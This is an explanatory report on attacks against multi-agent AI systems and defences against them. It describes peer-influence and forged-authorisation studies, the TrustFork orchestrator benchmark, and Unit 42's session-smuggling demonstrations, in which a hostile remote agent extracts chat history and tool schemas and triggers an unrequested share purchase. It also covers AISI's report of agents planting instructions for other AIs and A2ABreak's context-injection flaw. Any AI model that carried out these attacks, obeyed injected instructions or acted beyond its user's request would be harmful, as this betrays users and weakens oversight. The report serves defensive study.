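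The models did not edit the file in any of the 104 runs that mentioned another agent's example. In two of the three set-ups, the instructions included a warning not to treat a peer's behaviour as permission, but the models also made no edits in the 30 runs without that warning. With the forged authorisation, they edited the file in 3 of 52 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice, and Gemini did so once and undid the change on its next turn.

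These numbers are small, and the other agent set an example but didn't ask for anything, so the study doesn't show how 2026 models respond to a peer's request. It does suggest that a claim of authority is more dangerous than a peer's example. The claim was only a sentence, and a read-only test file would have made it harmless.

Newer models can also come to rely on a particular partner. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how often an agent paid to check a teammate's work. The four more capable models it tested cut their checking of a reliable partner by about 60–85%. Such trust is earned and often efficient, and the team that trusted fastest did best in that game. But it would also help an attacker who took over an agent with a good record, because the other agents would already be checking it much less.

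### Which subagent an orchestrator believes

An orchestrator also has to decide which agents to give work to and whose advice to follow. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined how displayed identity affects these choices. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks, each with an orchestrator and four subagents. Three subagents serve the user, and the fourth has a private goal that makes it ignore a danger, follow an attacker's plan or seek more authority. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it must choose a subagent to do the work.

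The orchestrator sees a roster of subagents. Depending on the task, the roster shows each subagent's model, its tier (top or cheaper) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. These labels may be true, false or missing. In one task, a user wants to free disk space, and the installed cleaning tool deletes every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to a risky subagent that the roster falsely listed as part of the orchestrator's family. Another subagent checked the work after the deletion.

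The researchers tested 16 combinations of eight orchestrator models and three harnesses (the software that runs the agents and carries messages between them), with 27,826 valid runs. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100.0% across the combinations.

The 72.0% figure applies only to runs in which evidence contradicted a subagent's response. No evidence contradicted any response in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four. The paper counts 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after contradiction. The average also gives every combination equal weight, however few contradictions occurred in it. Even so, disagreement among agents looks like a poor safety mechanism. When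 one response recommended a dangerous action and the orchestrator consulted all four subagents, a safer response was present in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

Labels had a large effect on which models the orchestrator consulted. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and in 74.6% with reversed labels. Some of this difference may come from the models behind the labels, because TrustFork doesn't pair every labelling with every team of models, and in the paper's examples the team changes along with the label. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that displayed identity has a strong influence, but probably not the exact size of the increase.

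### Hiding, proving and checking identity

Mao and colleagues then tested three defences, all with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. The first hid the identity cues. The second, attestation, kept the cues and added proof that they were genuine. The third made the orchestrator check a proposed action before any subagent carried it out. The researchers scored each run on eight measures of vulnerability, including the harm left at the end, which gave 24 comparisons with the undefended system across the three harnesses.

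Hiding identity improved 20 of the 24, more than either of the other defences. It particularly helped orchestrators notice risks and revise their choices after new evidence. The scores for final harm are less encouraging (higher is worse):

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide identity | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Attest identity | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
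| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding identity improved how orchestrators reached decisions, but it reduced final harm in only one harness. Attestation increased final harm in all three harnesses, though by very little in OpenClaw. The researchers attribute the increase to the proof making the risky subagent's label more credible. Attestation improved some other measures. The results cover only one orchestrator model, and differences of about a point may be noise.

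The explanation is plausible, because an attacker in TrustFork can either falsify a subagent's label or tamper with the text the subagent reads, and attestation addresses only false labels. As with a signed Agent Card, the attestation can be correct while the subagent's advice is harmful, and the orchestrator may believe the advice because of the attestation.

The benefit of checking before acting depended on the harness. Checking improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and in Pi, but only two in OpenClaw, where the orchestrator often received no safer response to compare. It also increased the average task time in OpenCode from 153 seconds to 341.

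### A safety credential on a wrong answer

A claim of trustworthiness can change a model's answer even without proof. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often agreed with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. They asked 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions and, for each model, kept only the questions it answered correctly on its own. Then they showed the model seven scripted participants who all gave the same wrong answer.

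The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled. The rate rose to 23.5% when the prompt gave the participants and the model the same status, either safety-aligned or safety-audited. Part of that increase came from the shared status. When the prompt left out the model's own status, the rate was 19.6%, which better reflects the effect of the credential alone.

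The credential also weakened correct dissent. When one participant without the credential gave the right answer and the credentialed majority gave the wrong one, the models, which again shared the majority's status, followed the majority 35.8% of the time, more often than when nobody dissented. In a system of agents, a correct warning from an agent without the credential might therefore make other agents more likely to accept the error.

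The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and answered quiz questions without writing out their reasoning. When Soffer and colleagues let the models reason first, agreement with an unlabelled wrong majority fell to 6.7%, and most effects of group labels disappeared. The team didn't repeat the credential test with reasoning, so the effect of credentials could be much smaller in agents that reason before acting.

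Gong and colleagues, by contrast, found that labels made no difference, probably because their messages contained an argument and cited evidence. The scripted participants gave only a letter, so the label was the only clue to who was right. If that is the reason, labels matter most for short messages with little in them to assess, such as a bare command from another agent.

### Showing the model an identity, or enforcing it outside

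Once a system has verified that a message m came from sender s, perhaps by a cryptographic signature, it can use this in two ways. It can add the verified sender's name to the receiving agent's context, so that the model's action becomes F(m, c + s), where c is the rest of the context. Or it can keep a list P(s) of the actions s may cause, and have ordinary software refuse any other action, whatever the model chooses.

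Adding a line with the sender's verified name changes how likely the model is to take each action, but it doesn't rule any action out. The experiments suggest that it can make the model more likely to accept a request it should refuse, because the model may treat the verified name as a reason to accept. A stated trust level can also have this effect. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents disclosed more information than they should have as the researchers raised the stated level of trust between them from 0.1 to 0.9.

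Source labels are reflected in a model's internal activations. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of four open-weight models, and these identified whether a text was labelled as system, user, document or memory with at least 97.5% accuracy. But further tests on two models showed that the classifiers depended on the label's wording rather than the source itself. A model can also register a label and still misjudge what that source is allowed to do, so the paper argues for enforcement outside the model.

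In the malware experiment, an accurate, verified label would not have helped, because the request did come from the question-answering agent. A list P(s) for that agent could have allowed it to request a few named operations but not to run arbitrary programs. The malware would then have failed even if the receiving agent had obeyed every request. Lupinacci and colleagues propose a similar layer between the model and the computer, which analyses every command with conventional tools before allowing it to run.

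Some answers depend on who is asking, as at Eon, so hiding all identity from the model isn't always practical. A designer can give the model the facts its task requires, leave out unnecessary brand names and safety badges, and keep permission decisions in software that the model's text can't change.

An orchestrator can't use outside enforcement to decide which of two permitted subagents is right, because if both may edit a file, the check will pass either one's edit. It needs evidence to choose between them, and it needs that evidence early. In the TrustFork runs where all four subagents replied and some evidence contradicted a response, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so later.

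## A remote agent that adds instructions in the middle of a conversation

In most of the attacks so far, the harmful text reached an agent all at once, in a ticket, a document or a single message. A remote agent can also attack over several turns of a conversation, using each answer to choose its next question. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, described this kind of attack in October 2025 and called it agent session smuggling.

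The evidence is two demonstrations that Unit 42 built itself. The team reported that it had not seen the attack in the wild and that the research revealed no flaw in A2A. The report also advertises Palo Alto Networks products meant to block such attacks.

### What makes a session stateful

A session is stateful if the agents keep a record of earlier messages and use it to interpret later ones. In A2A, a message's task ID and context ID connect it to that record. *A2ABreak* (2026) describes a separate risk, that a shared context ID may let a third party enter someone else's conversation.

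Agents need state in order to ask clarifying questions. If a client agent requests news about "the user's sector", the remote agent may have to ask which sector, and the one-word answer makes sense only next to the question. Session smuggling exploits this ordinary back-and-forth in three steps:

1. The client agent sends the remote agent a normal request.
2. Before answering, the remote agent sends back questions or further instructions. The client's model treats them as part of the job and responds, perhaps many times.
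3. The remote agent returns the answer that the client originally asked for.

The remote agent cannot read the client's context or use its tools directly. It has to get the client's model to do so.

Unit 42 considers MCP less exposed because MCP servers usually handle each tool call separately and don't use a language model to adapt their replies. But a hostile MCP server could run a model, and the client keeps the server's earlier results in its own context.

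### The two demonstrations

The client in both demonstrations was a financial assistant with tools to read the user's portfolio and profile and to buy and sell shares. The remote agent was a research assistant that was supposed to find and summarise company news. According to Unit 42's *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese version of the report, the client ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the remote agent on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unit 42 built both with Google's Agent Development Kit.

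In the first demonstration, the user looked up their portfolio and profile and then asked for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which replied with apparently harmless clarifying questions. As it answered them, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its chat history, its standing instructions, and the names and input schemas of its tools. The research assistant then supplied the news.

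In the second attack, the user again asked for news. The research assistant added what looked like further processing requirements, which led the financial assistant to call its share-buying tool and buy ten shares that nobody had ordered. The attacker was assumed to know already which tools the client had, either from public information or from an attack like the first.

In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news summary. Unit 42 saw the rest because it used a developer's interface that displays every internal action. In the first demonstration, the financial assistant's log has 17 rows between the news request and the final result. In the second, it has four, including the share purchase.

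Unit 42 attributes the attack's success partly to agents' built-in trust in one another. It cites the malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, but that experiment supports the explanation only weakly. Unit 42 gives no success rate and doesn't report trying the same requests in a single message, so its demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works or how much the conversation contributed.

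### Which checks would have passed

Unit 42 doesn't describe an API gateway in its set-up, but the usual checks would have found nothing wrong:

| Check | Why it passes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The research assistant is the agent that the client meant to contact | Whether that agent is honest |
| Authorization | The client may consult the research assistant and may trade for the user | Whether the user wanted this trade, or wanted the research assistant to have the chat history |
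| Input validation | The questions are valid text, and the order names a share and a quantity | Why the client placed the order |

These checks are even weaker when the hostile text comes back in replies to the company's own outgoing requests, as it did here. A company's gateway mainly examines requests coming in from outside.

*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through agent protocols, includes a class of tests in which a remote agent adds instructions in the middle of a conversation. Delivery is valid in every test, so the outcome depends on how much authority the receiver gives the remote text. The outcome is harmful if the receiver accepts a remote claim as a rule, a fact or a permission, and harmless if it treats the claim as data that it still has to verify.

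Unit 42 recommends signed Agent Cards, which would stop an impostor from posing as the research assistant and leave a reliable record of who took part. A signature doesn't show that the skills on the card are real, however. Signed cards also wouldn't have prevented either demonstration, because the research assistant was hostile but correctly identified. Unit 42 acknowledges that verifying an agent's identity doesn't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation*, an entry in a list of AI risks, puts session smuggling in the same category as impersonation and mainly prescribes identity checks, which don't address the case Unit 42 demonstrated.

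### Why checking each message isn't enough

Suppose the research assistant asks which companies the briefing should cover, then roughly how much the user has invested in each, then whether the user plans to sell any of those investments soon. Each question could help tailor the briefing, but a stranger who has all three answers knows roughly what the user owns and whether they plan to sell.

A filter that checks one reply at a time can limit the amount of private information in each of the client's replies to T, but over n turns the total can still reach n × T. To limit the total, the filter has to keep a record of earlier replies. Even then, the total may understate the harm, because two facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together.

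The conversation also changes how the client reads later messages. Let cₖ be the client's context before message mₖ arrives, and let rₖ be its reply. Then:

rₖ = F(mₖ, cₖ) and cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + mₖ + rₖ

By turn k, the remote agent has written part of cₖ and influenced the client's own replies in it. It can do this through conversation alone, whereas an attacker in the earlier bank-account example needs email or shared memory.

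Unit 42's examples are not the clearest illustration, because a careful check on single messages might have caught both. A news service has no obvious need for a client's tool schemas, and a request to buy shares has little to do with summarising news.

Other research gives better evidence that conversation matters. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. With a guardrail in place, attacks that escalated over a conversation succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than separate requests against every model. Against Claude, the escalating attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time with the guardrail, while separate requests succeeded 33.7% of the time without it. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites research in which human attackers who used several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that kept the success rate of single-turn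 attacks below 10%. In both cases the attacker acted as a user, so the figures may not apply to a remote agent.

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested conversations in which a personal assistant planned a trip, a house purchase or insurance cover with a service provider's agent, which carried out one of 864 attacks. The attacks typically appeared in the second or third turn, after the agents had made some progress. In the travel tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind Unit 42's financial assistant, disclosed the targeted information in 67.2% of privacy attacks and took a harmful action or accepted a manipulated choice in 32.6% of security attacks. The corresponding rates were 88.5% and 55.3% for GPT-5, and 55.8% and 4.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

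### Asking the user through a separate channel

Unit 42 calls human approval of sensitive actions the most effective defence, provided the approval request goes out of band, through a channel the model can't influence. This might be a fixed part of the app or a push notification.

This would very probably have stopped the share purchase, because a user who had asked for news would have received a request to approve an order for ten shares. Without the separate channel, a misled model could describe the order as a routine step. Software should therefore generate the request from the tool call itself and state the share and quantity. It must also carry out exactly the action it showed. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) examines this condition in detail.

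The first demonstration is harder to stop this way. The financial assistant disclosed the information by answering another agent's questions, which is part of its normal work, and most systems wouldn't treat that as a sensitive action. The company could require approval for every message to an outside agent, but the user would then have to read the whole exchange and judge each answer.

Unit 42 also suggests showing users what the client agent is doing, through live logs or a notice when a remote agent gives instructions. A user who saw a share purchase in the middle of a news search would know something was wrong. But the display doesn't stop the purchase, and by the time the user notices that the client agent has disclosed information, the remote agent already has it. Few people will read 17 rows of log for a news summary. An automatic alert would be more practical, for example when a simple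 request leads to an unusually long exchange.

### Comparing each turn with the original task

Unit 42's remaining proposal, context grounding, monitors the conversation itself. At the start of a session, the client agent stores a "task anchor" based on the user's request. It then compares each of the remote agent's instructions with the anchor and ends the session if the conversation moves too far from it.

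Unit 42 doesn't specify how to make the comparison. One common method uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. If e(a) is the embedding of the anchor and e(m) that of a message, the client could continue only if their similarity is high enough:

cos(e(a), e(m)) ≥ θ

The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings, and the designer chooses the threshold θ. This check would probably catch an abrupt change of subject, such as a request to buy shares during a search for general technology news. It would work less well in the demonstration, where news, portfolio and trading all belong to finance.

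A hostile agent's question is even harder to detect when it is relevant to the task. A research assistant might ask which companies the user owns, either to choose the right news or to steal the answer, and use the same words in both cases. Any check that uses only the anchor and the message must give both the same result. Gomaa and colleagues likewise call the boundary between legitimate clarification and manipulation ambiguous.

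Their results suggest that relevance to the task is a poor guide to safety. In the privacy tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the assistant disclosed information more often when it was closer to the task:

| Information the outside agent asked for | Insurance | House purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for the task, but only in general terms | 94.1% | 90.9% |
| On the same subject, but unnecessary | 83.2% | 77.8% |
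| Unrelated to the task | 57.7% | 71.7% |

The margins of error are wide, especially for the smaller groups. Still, context grounding would best stop questions about unrelated information, which the assistant was already somewhat more likely to withhold.

One of the house-purchase attacks suggests that the check would work better on the assistant's answer. The outside agent reasonably asks about the buyer's needs for guest accommodation. A suitable answer is that the buyer needs a room for family visits. The assistant fails the test if it adds that a partner's parents come every month from Vancouver. Because the question is the same in both cases, the useful check is whether the answer gives more detail than this recipient needs for this task.

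Nobody appears to have measured how well context grounding works against a hostile agent's clarifying questions. *Drift No More* (2026) has the closest test of a task anchor, but it covers agents that wander off task by accident. In a pilot study of 200 conversations, the average similarity between an agent's internal state and its task fell from 0.82 to 0.45 when the agent drifted. The people labelling the conversations disagreed most about actions that were helpful at that moment but outside the agent's authority, and answering a stranger's plausible question is often such an action.

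A proper test would include honest questions as well as hostile ones. *TACT-Bench* (2026) notes that a refusal rate alone can reward an agent that blocks legitimate requests along with malicious ones. A context-grounding system that ended every session at the first question would stop the attack, but it would be useless because it would also block honest questions.

### Restricting what the two agents can exchange

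In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) restrict what can pass between the agents rather than try to recognise hostile questions. They argue that an attacker can keep rephrasing a message until a detector misses it.

The first filter converts the outside agent's message into a fixed set of fields, such as a hotel's price per night and star rating. A language model does the conversion, and ordinary software then removes any field that isn't on the list and any value of the wrong type. The filter also replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1", so an attacker can't hide an instruction in a hotel's name. The second filter rewrites the user's data before the assistant reads it, for example by reducing a home address to "the Paris area". This filter never receives the outside agent's messages, so they can't influence it.

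The researchers tested the filters on the *ConVerse* attacks. The results for GPT-5 in the travel tests were:

| Defence | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Generalise the user's data | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Convert messages to fields | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

GPT-5's plans stayed about as complete as before, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's became slightly less complete. The filters had some advantage on the benchmark because a model had written their rules from sample conversations with half of the test users. The outside agent can still lie within a permitted field, for instance about a price.

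The method suits travel booking better than Unit 42's example. A news summary is free text, and Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't work for a system whose purpose is to read arbitrary text. The method's second filter would still help, because an agent that asks for market news needs only the topic and perhaps a few company names. If the software keeps the chat history and the trading tools away from the model that talks to the research assistant, that model can't disclose the history or buy the shares.

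### Incidents since the demonstrations

No one appears to have reported a real attack of this exact kind as of December 2026. Researchers found the closest case before any known attacker did. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, August 2026) describes what the security company Pillar Security calls the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. It involved Google's public code repository for the Agent Development Kit, the same software that Unit 42 had used.

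*«Агент против агента»* (Antipov, 2026) explains that one agent in the repository read text from any outsider but posted comments with a project member's credentials. An injected instruction could make it post a command that started a second, more powerful agent reserved for the project's maintainers. The command passed authorization because it came from a member's account. A separate account for the first agent would have prevented most of the attack. Google fixed the problem but paid no bounty, because an attacker would still have had to persuade a person to accept the malicious code. The attack resembles the ServiceNow case more than session smuggling, because it relied on someone else's authority and needed no extended conversation.

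Agents have also tried to influence other agents without an attacker telling them to. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says one agent tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. These agents communicated through public posts rather than a shared session, but the incident suggests that a remote agent could add its own instructions even if the company running it is honest.

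## Conversation identifiers in the Agent2Agent protocol that have no owner

In session smuggling, the attacker is one of the two agents in the conversation. A2A may also let a third agent join. *A2ABreak*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, analyzes version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification. Its main finding concerns the context ID, which ties a message to a stored conversation. The specification requires servers to control who can reach a task but has no explicit rule about who can join a conversation.

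### How the researchers searched the specification

The A2A specification is a long document in ordinary English, with keywords such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY to show how binding each rule is. To make it systematically searchable, the researchers used two Claude models to extract 929 statements and check each one against the original text. Of these, 283 described states or changes between them, such as a task moving from "submitted" to "working". The rest described which fields an object contains. After merging duplicates, the researchers had a finite-state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, which are the permitted moves between states.

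The models then searched for gaps, such as a sensitive transition with no authorization check. A gap counted as a vulnerability only if an attacker could exploit it through valid transitions, the attack violated a security goal stated in the specification, and no rule, however weak, prevented it.

The attacker in this analysis is an authenticated agent that follows every MUST and SHOULD in the protocol and enables every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards. It may be a client that sends requests, a server that receives them, or an intermediary that does both. All other parties comply just as fully, so any attack that still works results from the protocol's rules and not from a careless installation.

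### How another client joins the conversation

Context IDs help an agent understand requests that refer to earlier ones. In an example from the A2A Protocol's documentation, a client asks for an image of a sailboat. If the client later asks for a change without identifying the image, the agent can use the context to work out which image the client means.

Suppose the purchasing agent is discussing the printer's invoice with the payments agent. The company's travel agent, which books flights, may also send messages to the payments agent. On a server that keeps history by context ID alone, the intrusion would go like this:

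| Request | IDs supplied | Server's response |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent opens a conversation | None | Creates context X and task 1, and returns both IDs |
| Purchasing agent makes another request | Context X | Creates task 2 and gives the model the history of X |
| Travel agent tries to fetch task 1 | Task 1 | Refuses, because the travel agent has no access to task 1 |
| Travel agent sends a message | Context X | Creates task 3 and gives the model the history of X |

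The last request passes the three ordinary checks. The travel agent's token is genuine, it may send messages to the payments agent, and the message has the right form. A2A adds one check specific to these identifiers. If a message contains both a task ID t and a context ID x, the server must confirm that they belong together:

context(t) = x

The travel agent supplied no task ID, so the server had nothing to compare. Leaving it out is normal, because the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a client start a new task in an existing conversation with only the context ID. The A2A Project (2026) added the comparison to its Java software in March. It stops a client from pairing a task with the wrong conversation, but a client can still enter another client's conversation by giving only its context ID.

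The missing check is whether the caller owns the conversation:

caller = owner(x)

The A2A Project's data tables list no owner field for tasks or messages. To enforce the specification's access rules for tasks, a server must still keep some record of who may see each one. No rule explicitly requires a similar record for contexts.

### What the intruder learns and what it changes

The intruder can learn what the victim has discussed. Access control stops the travel agent from opening task 1, but it doesn't cover the model's replies, so the travel agent can ask the payments agent's model what the parties have agreed so far. The model has the history in its context and may reveal the printer's prices or bank details, or an earlier approval.

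The intruder also changes the history that the victim relies on. Let c be the conversation before the intrusion, m_B the intruder's message and r_B the reply. The victim's next message is m_A. Then:

r_B = F(m_B, c)

c′ = c + m_B + r_B

r_A = F(m_A, c′)

The leak happens in the first line, where the intruder gets an answer shaped by the victim's history. In the third line, the intruder's text contaminates the victim's answer.

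With an ordinary message, the travel agent could add the false sentence from the earlier example, that the printer has moved to the account ending 902. When the purchasing agent next says "go ahead", the money might go to that account. A check against verified supplier records would still block the payment, but it wouldn't correct a false statement in the payments agent's written answer.

The purchasing agent might not notice the intrusion, because when a client lists the tasks in a context, the server must return only those that the client may see. If the server separates tasks by client, the purchasing agent's list for context X contains tasks 1 and 2 but not task 3. The company that runs the payments agent could find the intrusion more easily by looking for contexts that several clients have used.

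The harm depends on the server, since one that stores no history under the context ID has nothing to leak this way.

### How an attacker could learn an identifier

*A2ABreak* assumes that the attacker already knows a valid context ID. Guessing one is impractical if the server generates it well. The specification suggests a UUID, a standard type of long identifier, and the most common random version has 122 random bits. With G guesses against N active conversations, the chance of a hit is roughly:

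G × N / 2¹²²

At a billion guesses a second for a year, against a million conversations, this is about 6 in a quadrillion.

But the UUID is only a suggestion, and implementations differ in who creates the identifier. In Google Cloud's *Task* documentation, the server creates it. In EMQX's *Send Follow-Up Turns Using Task.context_id and Resume Interrupted Tasks*, a design for A2A over a messaging system, the client generates a random UUID, but another client might use a customer number. Eon's workaround, which puts the user's identity in the context ID, could make identifiers predictable on an open network.

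A random identifier can also leak. A sample request in Ghumare's guide includes the context ID in the web address, which web servers routinely log. Ghumare also advises developers to label their performance traces with context IDs, which helps with debugging but gives more people and programs access to the IDs. The specification restricts logging of credentials, but it doesn't class a context ID as one.

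Some designs share the identifier deliberately. Microsoft (2026) describes a pattern in which specialist agents use a context ID to retrieve the conversation from shared storage. A specialist could keep the ID after finishing its part of the work. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes a design that limits this spread. Each broker creates new identifiers for the requests it receives, so the original client never sees the ones used further down the chain.

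The attacker therefore needs both an account with the same agent and a leaked or predictable identifier. A colleague's compromised agent, a former participant or another customer of a shared service is thus a more likely attacker than a stranger on the internet. These requirements limit who can attack, but they aren't a good substitute for access control. Ghumare advises developers not to grant access to a task just because the requester has its ID, and the same reasoning applies to a conversation.

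### Does the specification already forbid this?

The specification requires authorization checks on every request and applies its access limits to operations on "tasks and other resources". This is broader than *A2ABreak*'s account, in which the compulsory access rules apply only to task operations. In *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), AGNTCY, an open-source project on agent infrastructure, also interprets the rule as covering every A2A operation. If a stored conversation is a resource, a compliant server already has to refuse the travel agent.

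This matters because the researchers excluded any attack that an existing rule prevents. They dropped four other candidates for that reason.

There is also a good case for the researchers' reading. The specification's list of operations that need access limits covers finding, reading, cancelling and following tasks, but not sending a message into an existing context. The specification also lets each agent define its own access boundaries, so an agent could arguably comply while letting every logged-in client use every conversation. It seems fairer to conclude that the specification permits vulnerable servers than that every compliant server is vulnerable.

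The researchers supported their finding with a model in Alloy, a language for describing a system's rules. Alloy's software searches for a situation that satisfies those rules but breaks a stated property. With A2A's existing protections, it found a situation where one client entered another client's conversation. After the researchers added an ownership rule, the property held.

The counterexample proves that the rules, as the researchers wrote them, allow the intrusion, but not that the researchers were right to leave conversations out of "other resources". Alloy searches only up to a chosen size, so finding no counterexample after the fix is good evidence that the fix works but not a complete proof. The researchers did not test any particular server.

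A more explicit rule would help even if the broader reading is correct. A2A agents are opaque to each other, so a client can't check which reading the other agent has adopted.

### An ownership rule and existing safeguards

The researchers propose that the server record the authenticated client that created each context. It would then accept a message in context x only if:

caller = owner(x) or caller ∈ S(x)

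S(x) is the set of other participants the owner has approved. If neither condition holds, the server must return an authorization error and must not add the history to the request. The check only compares identities, so it works no matter how ambiguous the message is.

Approved sharing is necessary because some conversations legitimately involve several clients. The purchasing agent might need to bring in a finance agent. But even if a conversation has an owner, an approved participant could still add a false bank account.

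When clients choose their own context IDs, a server may accept any unused ID but reject one that belongs to somebody else. A client can then discover which IDs are in use by trying them. The server can avoid this by storing each conversation under the pair (owner, context ID), so that two clients can use the same ID without reaching the same history.

Some software already gives conversations a form of ownership. MuleSoft's broker stores conversation memory under the caller's authenticated identity and rejects references to another user's tasks. If it can't establish an identity, it doesn't use the memory. Memory expires after 24 hours by default and 30 days at most, which limits how long false text can remain there.

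The choice of owner still matters. In one MuleSoft example, the user identity comes from the client program's login. If two employees use the same program, the broker would treat them as one user unless the company configured it differently. Either employee could then pass an ownership check on the other's conversation and read it.

The A2A Java SDK, a software kit for building A2A agents, has an optional component that checks access to tasks. When a client creates a task, the component checks that the client is allowed to do so, then records who owns the task. According to the documentation, anyone serving several users should enable it. However, the component is designed to isolate tasks, and *A2ABreak* already assumes that tasks are isolated.

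The researchers reported context injection to A2A's maintainers. They also reported a flaw that prevents agents late in a delegation chain from verifying who made the original request. The project's Technical Steering Committee responded, and the researchers say they are working with it on the specification. As of December 2026, no released version of the specification appears to include a rule on context ownership.

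### Shared memory without ownership

Agents' long-term memory can have the same weakness, and an attacker may not need an identifier to exploit it. Many memory systems use semantic search, which finds records similar in meaning to the current request. If the search covers everyone's records, an attacker can retrieve a victim's information by asking about the right subject, or plant a note that resembles a question the victim is likely to ask later.

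A user label on each record doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Associate memory with users and select scoped reads*, a guide from the database company Neo4j, explains how to attach a user identifier to an agent's memory but warns that this doesn't establish access control. It also warns that one kind of semantic search ignores the session filter. A developer who relied on that filter could accidentally mix conversations. For independent customers, the guide recommends separate databases with their own authorization.

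SurrealDB's *Contexts and scope* describes stronger separation. Each memory space has its own access keys, and a key for one space doesn't work in another. Within a space, a record carries one or more sets of scope tags, and a reader must match every tag in at least one set. A record that belongs to two people has a set for each of them. This resembles the owner-approved sharing the researchers propose for A2A, although permission to read a record is different from permission to change it.

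In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) survey threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with persistent memory. They note that an agent may repeatedly retrieve a planted record long after its original source has disappeared. Deleting the malicious email or blocking the intruder's account would then leave the record in memory. To clean the memory, an operator needs to know the source of each record and of any summaries that an agent has derived from it.

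Shared memory can also spread honest mistakes. If an agent stored one Eon team's definition of "active customer" as a general fact, it could give another team the wrong figures. To prevent this, the system would have to record which team the definition applies to and retrieve it only for that team.

### Signed cards with false skill claims

*A2ABreak* also reports a finding about how a client chooses an agent. The publisher writes the names, descriptions and tags that list an agent's skills in its Agent Card, and a client may use these to decide where to send a job.

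Suppose a hostile agent advertises tax expertise. A client finds its agent card, verifies the signature, logs in and sends a company's accounts. The agent keeps the accounts and returns invented figures in the correct format. Other agents may then use the figures in their own work. The signature and the login confirm who the agent is, but not that it can do the work or will keep the accounts confidential.

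Ghumare advises clients to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. That decision is hard to automate from the card alone, because A2A doesn't define what a skill's name means. Matching a job to an agent takes either a language model or a routing table that the client maintains.

The researchers suggest letting an independent organisation sign a statement that names the skill, the agent, the agent's signing key and how long the statement is valid. The client would get the organisation's key from its own trusted list, since a hostile agent could put its own key on the card. For sensitive jobs, the client would have to verify the statement before sending any data.

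This is sensible, but it depends on the quality of the independent assessment, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave while running. In the TrustFork experiments, genuine proof of identity sometimes made a risky subagent more persuasive. Ordinary software could instead use the statement to decide which agents may receive the accounts, without presenting it to the model as a reason to believe their answers.

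It's debatable whether false skill claims are a flaw in A2A specifically. No message format can establish that an agent gives good tax advice. A standard way to attach an outside assessment would still be useful, because otherwise each client has to invent its own.

### The other findings and their reliability

The researchers validated 11 vulnerabilities and describe three in detail: context injection, unattested skills and the loss of identity in delegation chains. They list the other eight by name and category:

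| Finding | What the name refers to | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Signing-key trust gap | How a client decides which keys to trust for signed cards | Confidentiality |
| Leakage after revocation | An open stream continues after the client loses access | Confidentiality |
| Result-chunk integrity gap | A result arrives in pieces without adequate protection against changes | Integrity |
| Concurrent access | Something changes between a check and the action it permits | Integrity and confidentiality |
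| Unverified webhook address | A client chooses where the agent sends updates | Availability and confidentiality |
| Authorization scope amplification | An authorization request during a task leads to excessive access | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Circular delegation | Agents wait for one another indefinitely | Availability |
| No timeout after an interruption | A paused task never has to end | Availability |

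Most of these have little to do with how a model interprets text. They would also be problems in a protocol for conventional programs.

The evidence that the 11 are real is moderately good. Five runs of the analysis produced 17 candidates, and an automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the remaining 16 and found one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules already prevented. That left 11 confirmed out of 15 distinct candidates, or 73.3%. The reviewers had built the tool themselves, so their review wasn't independent.

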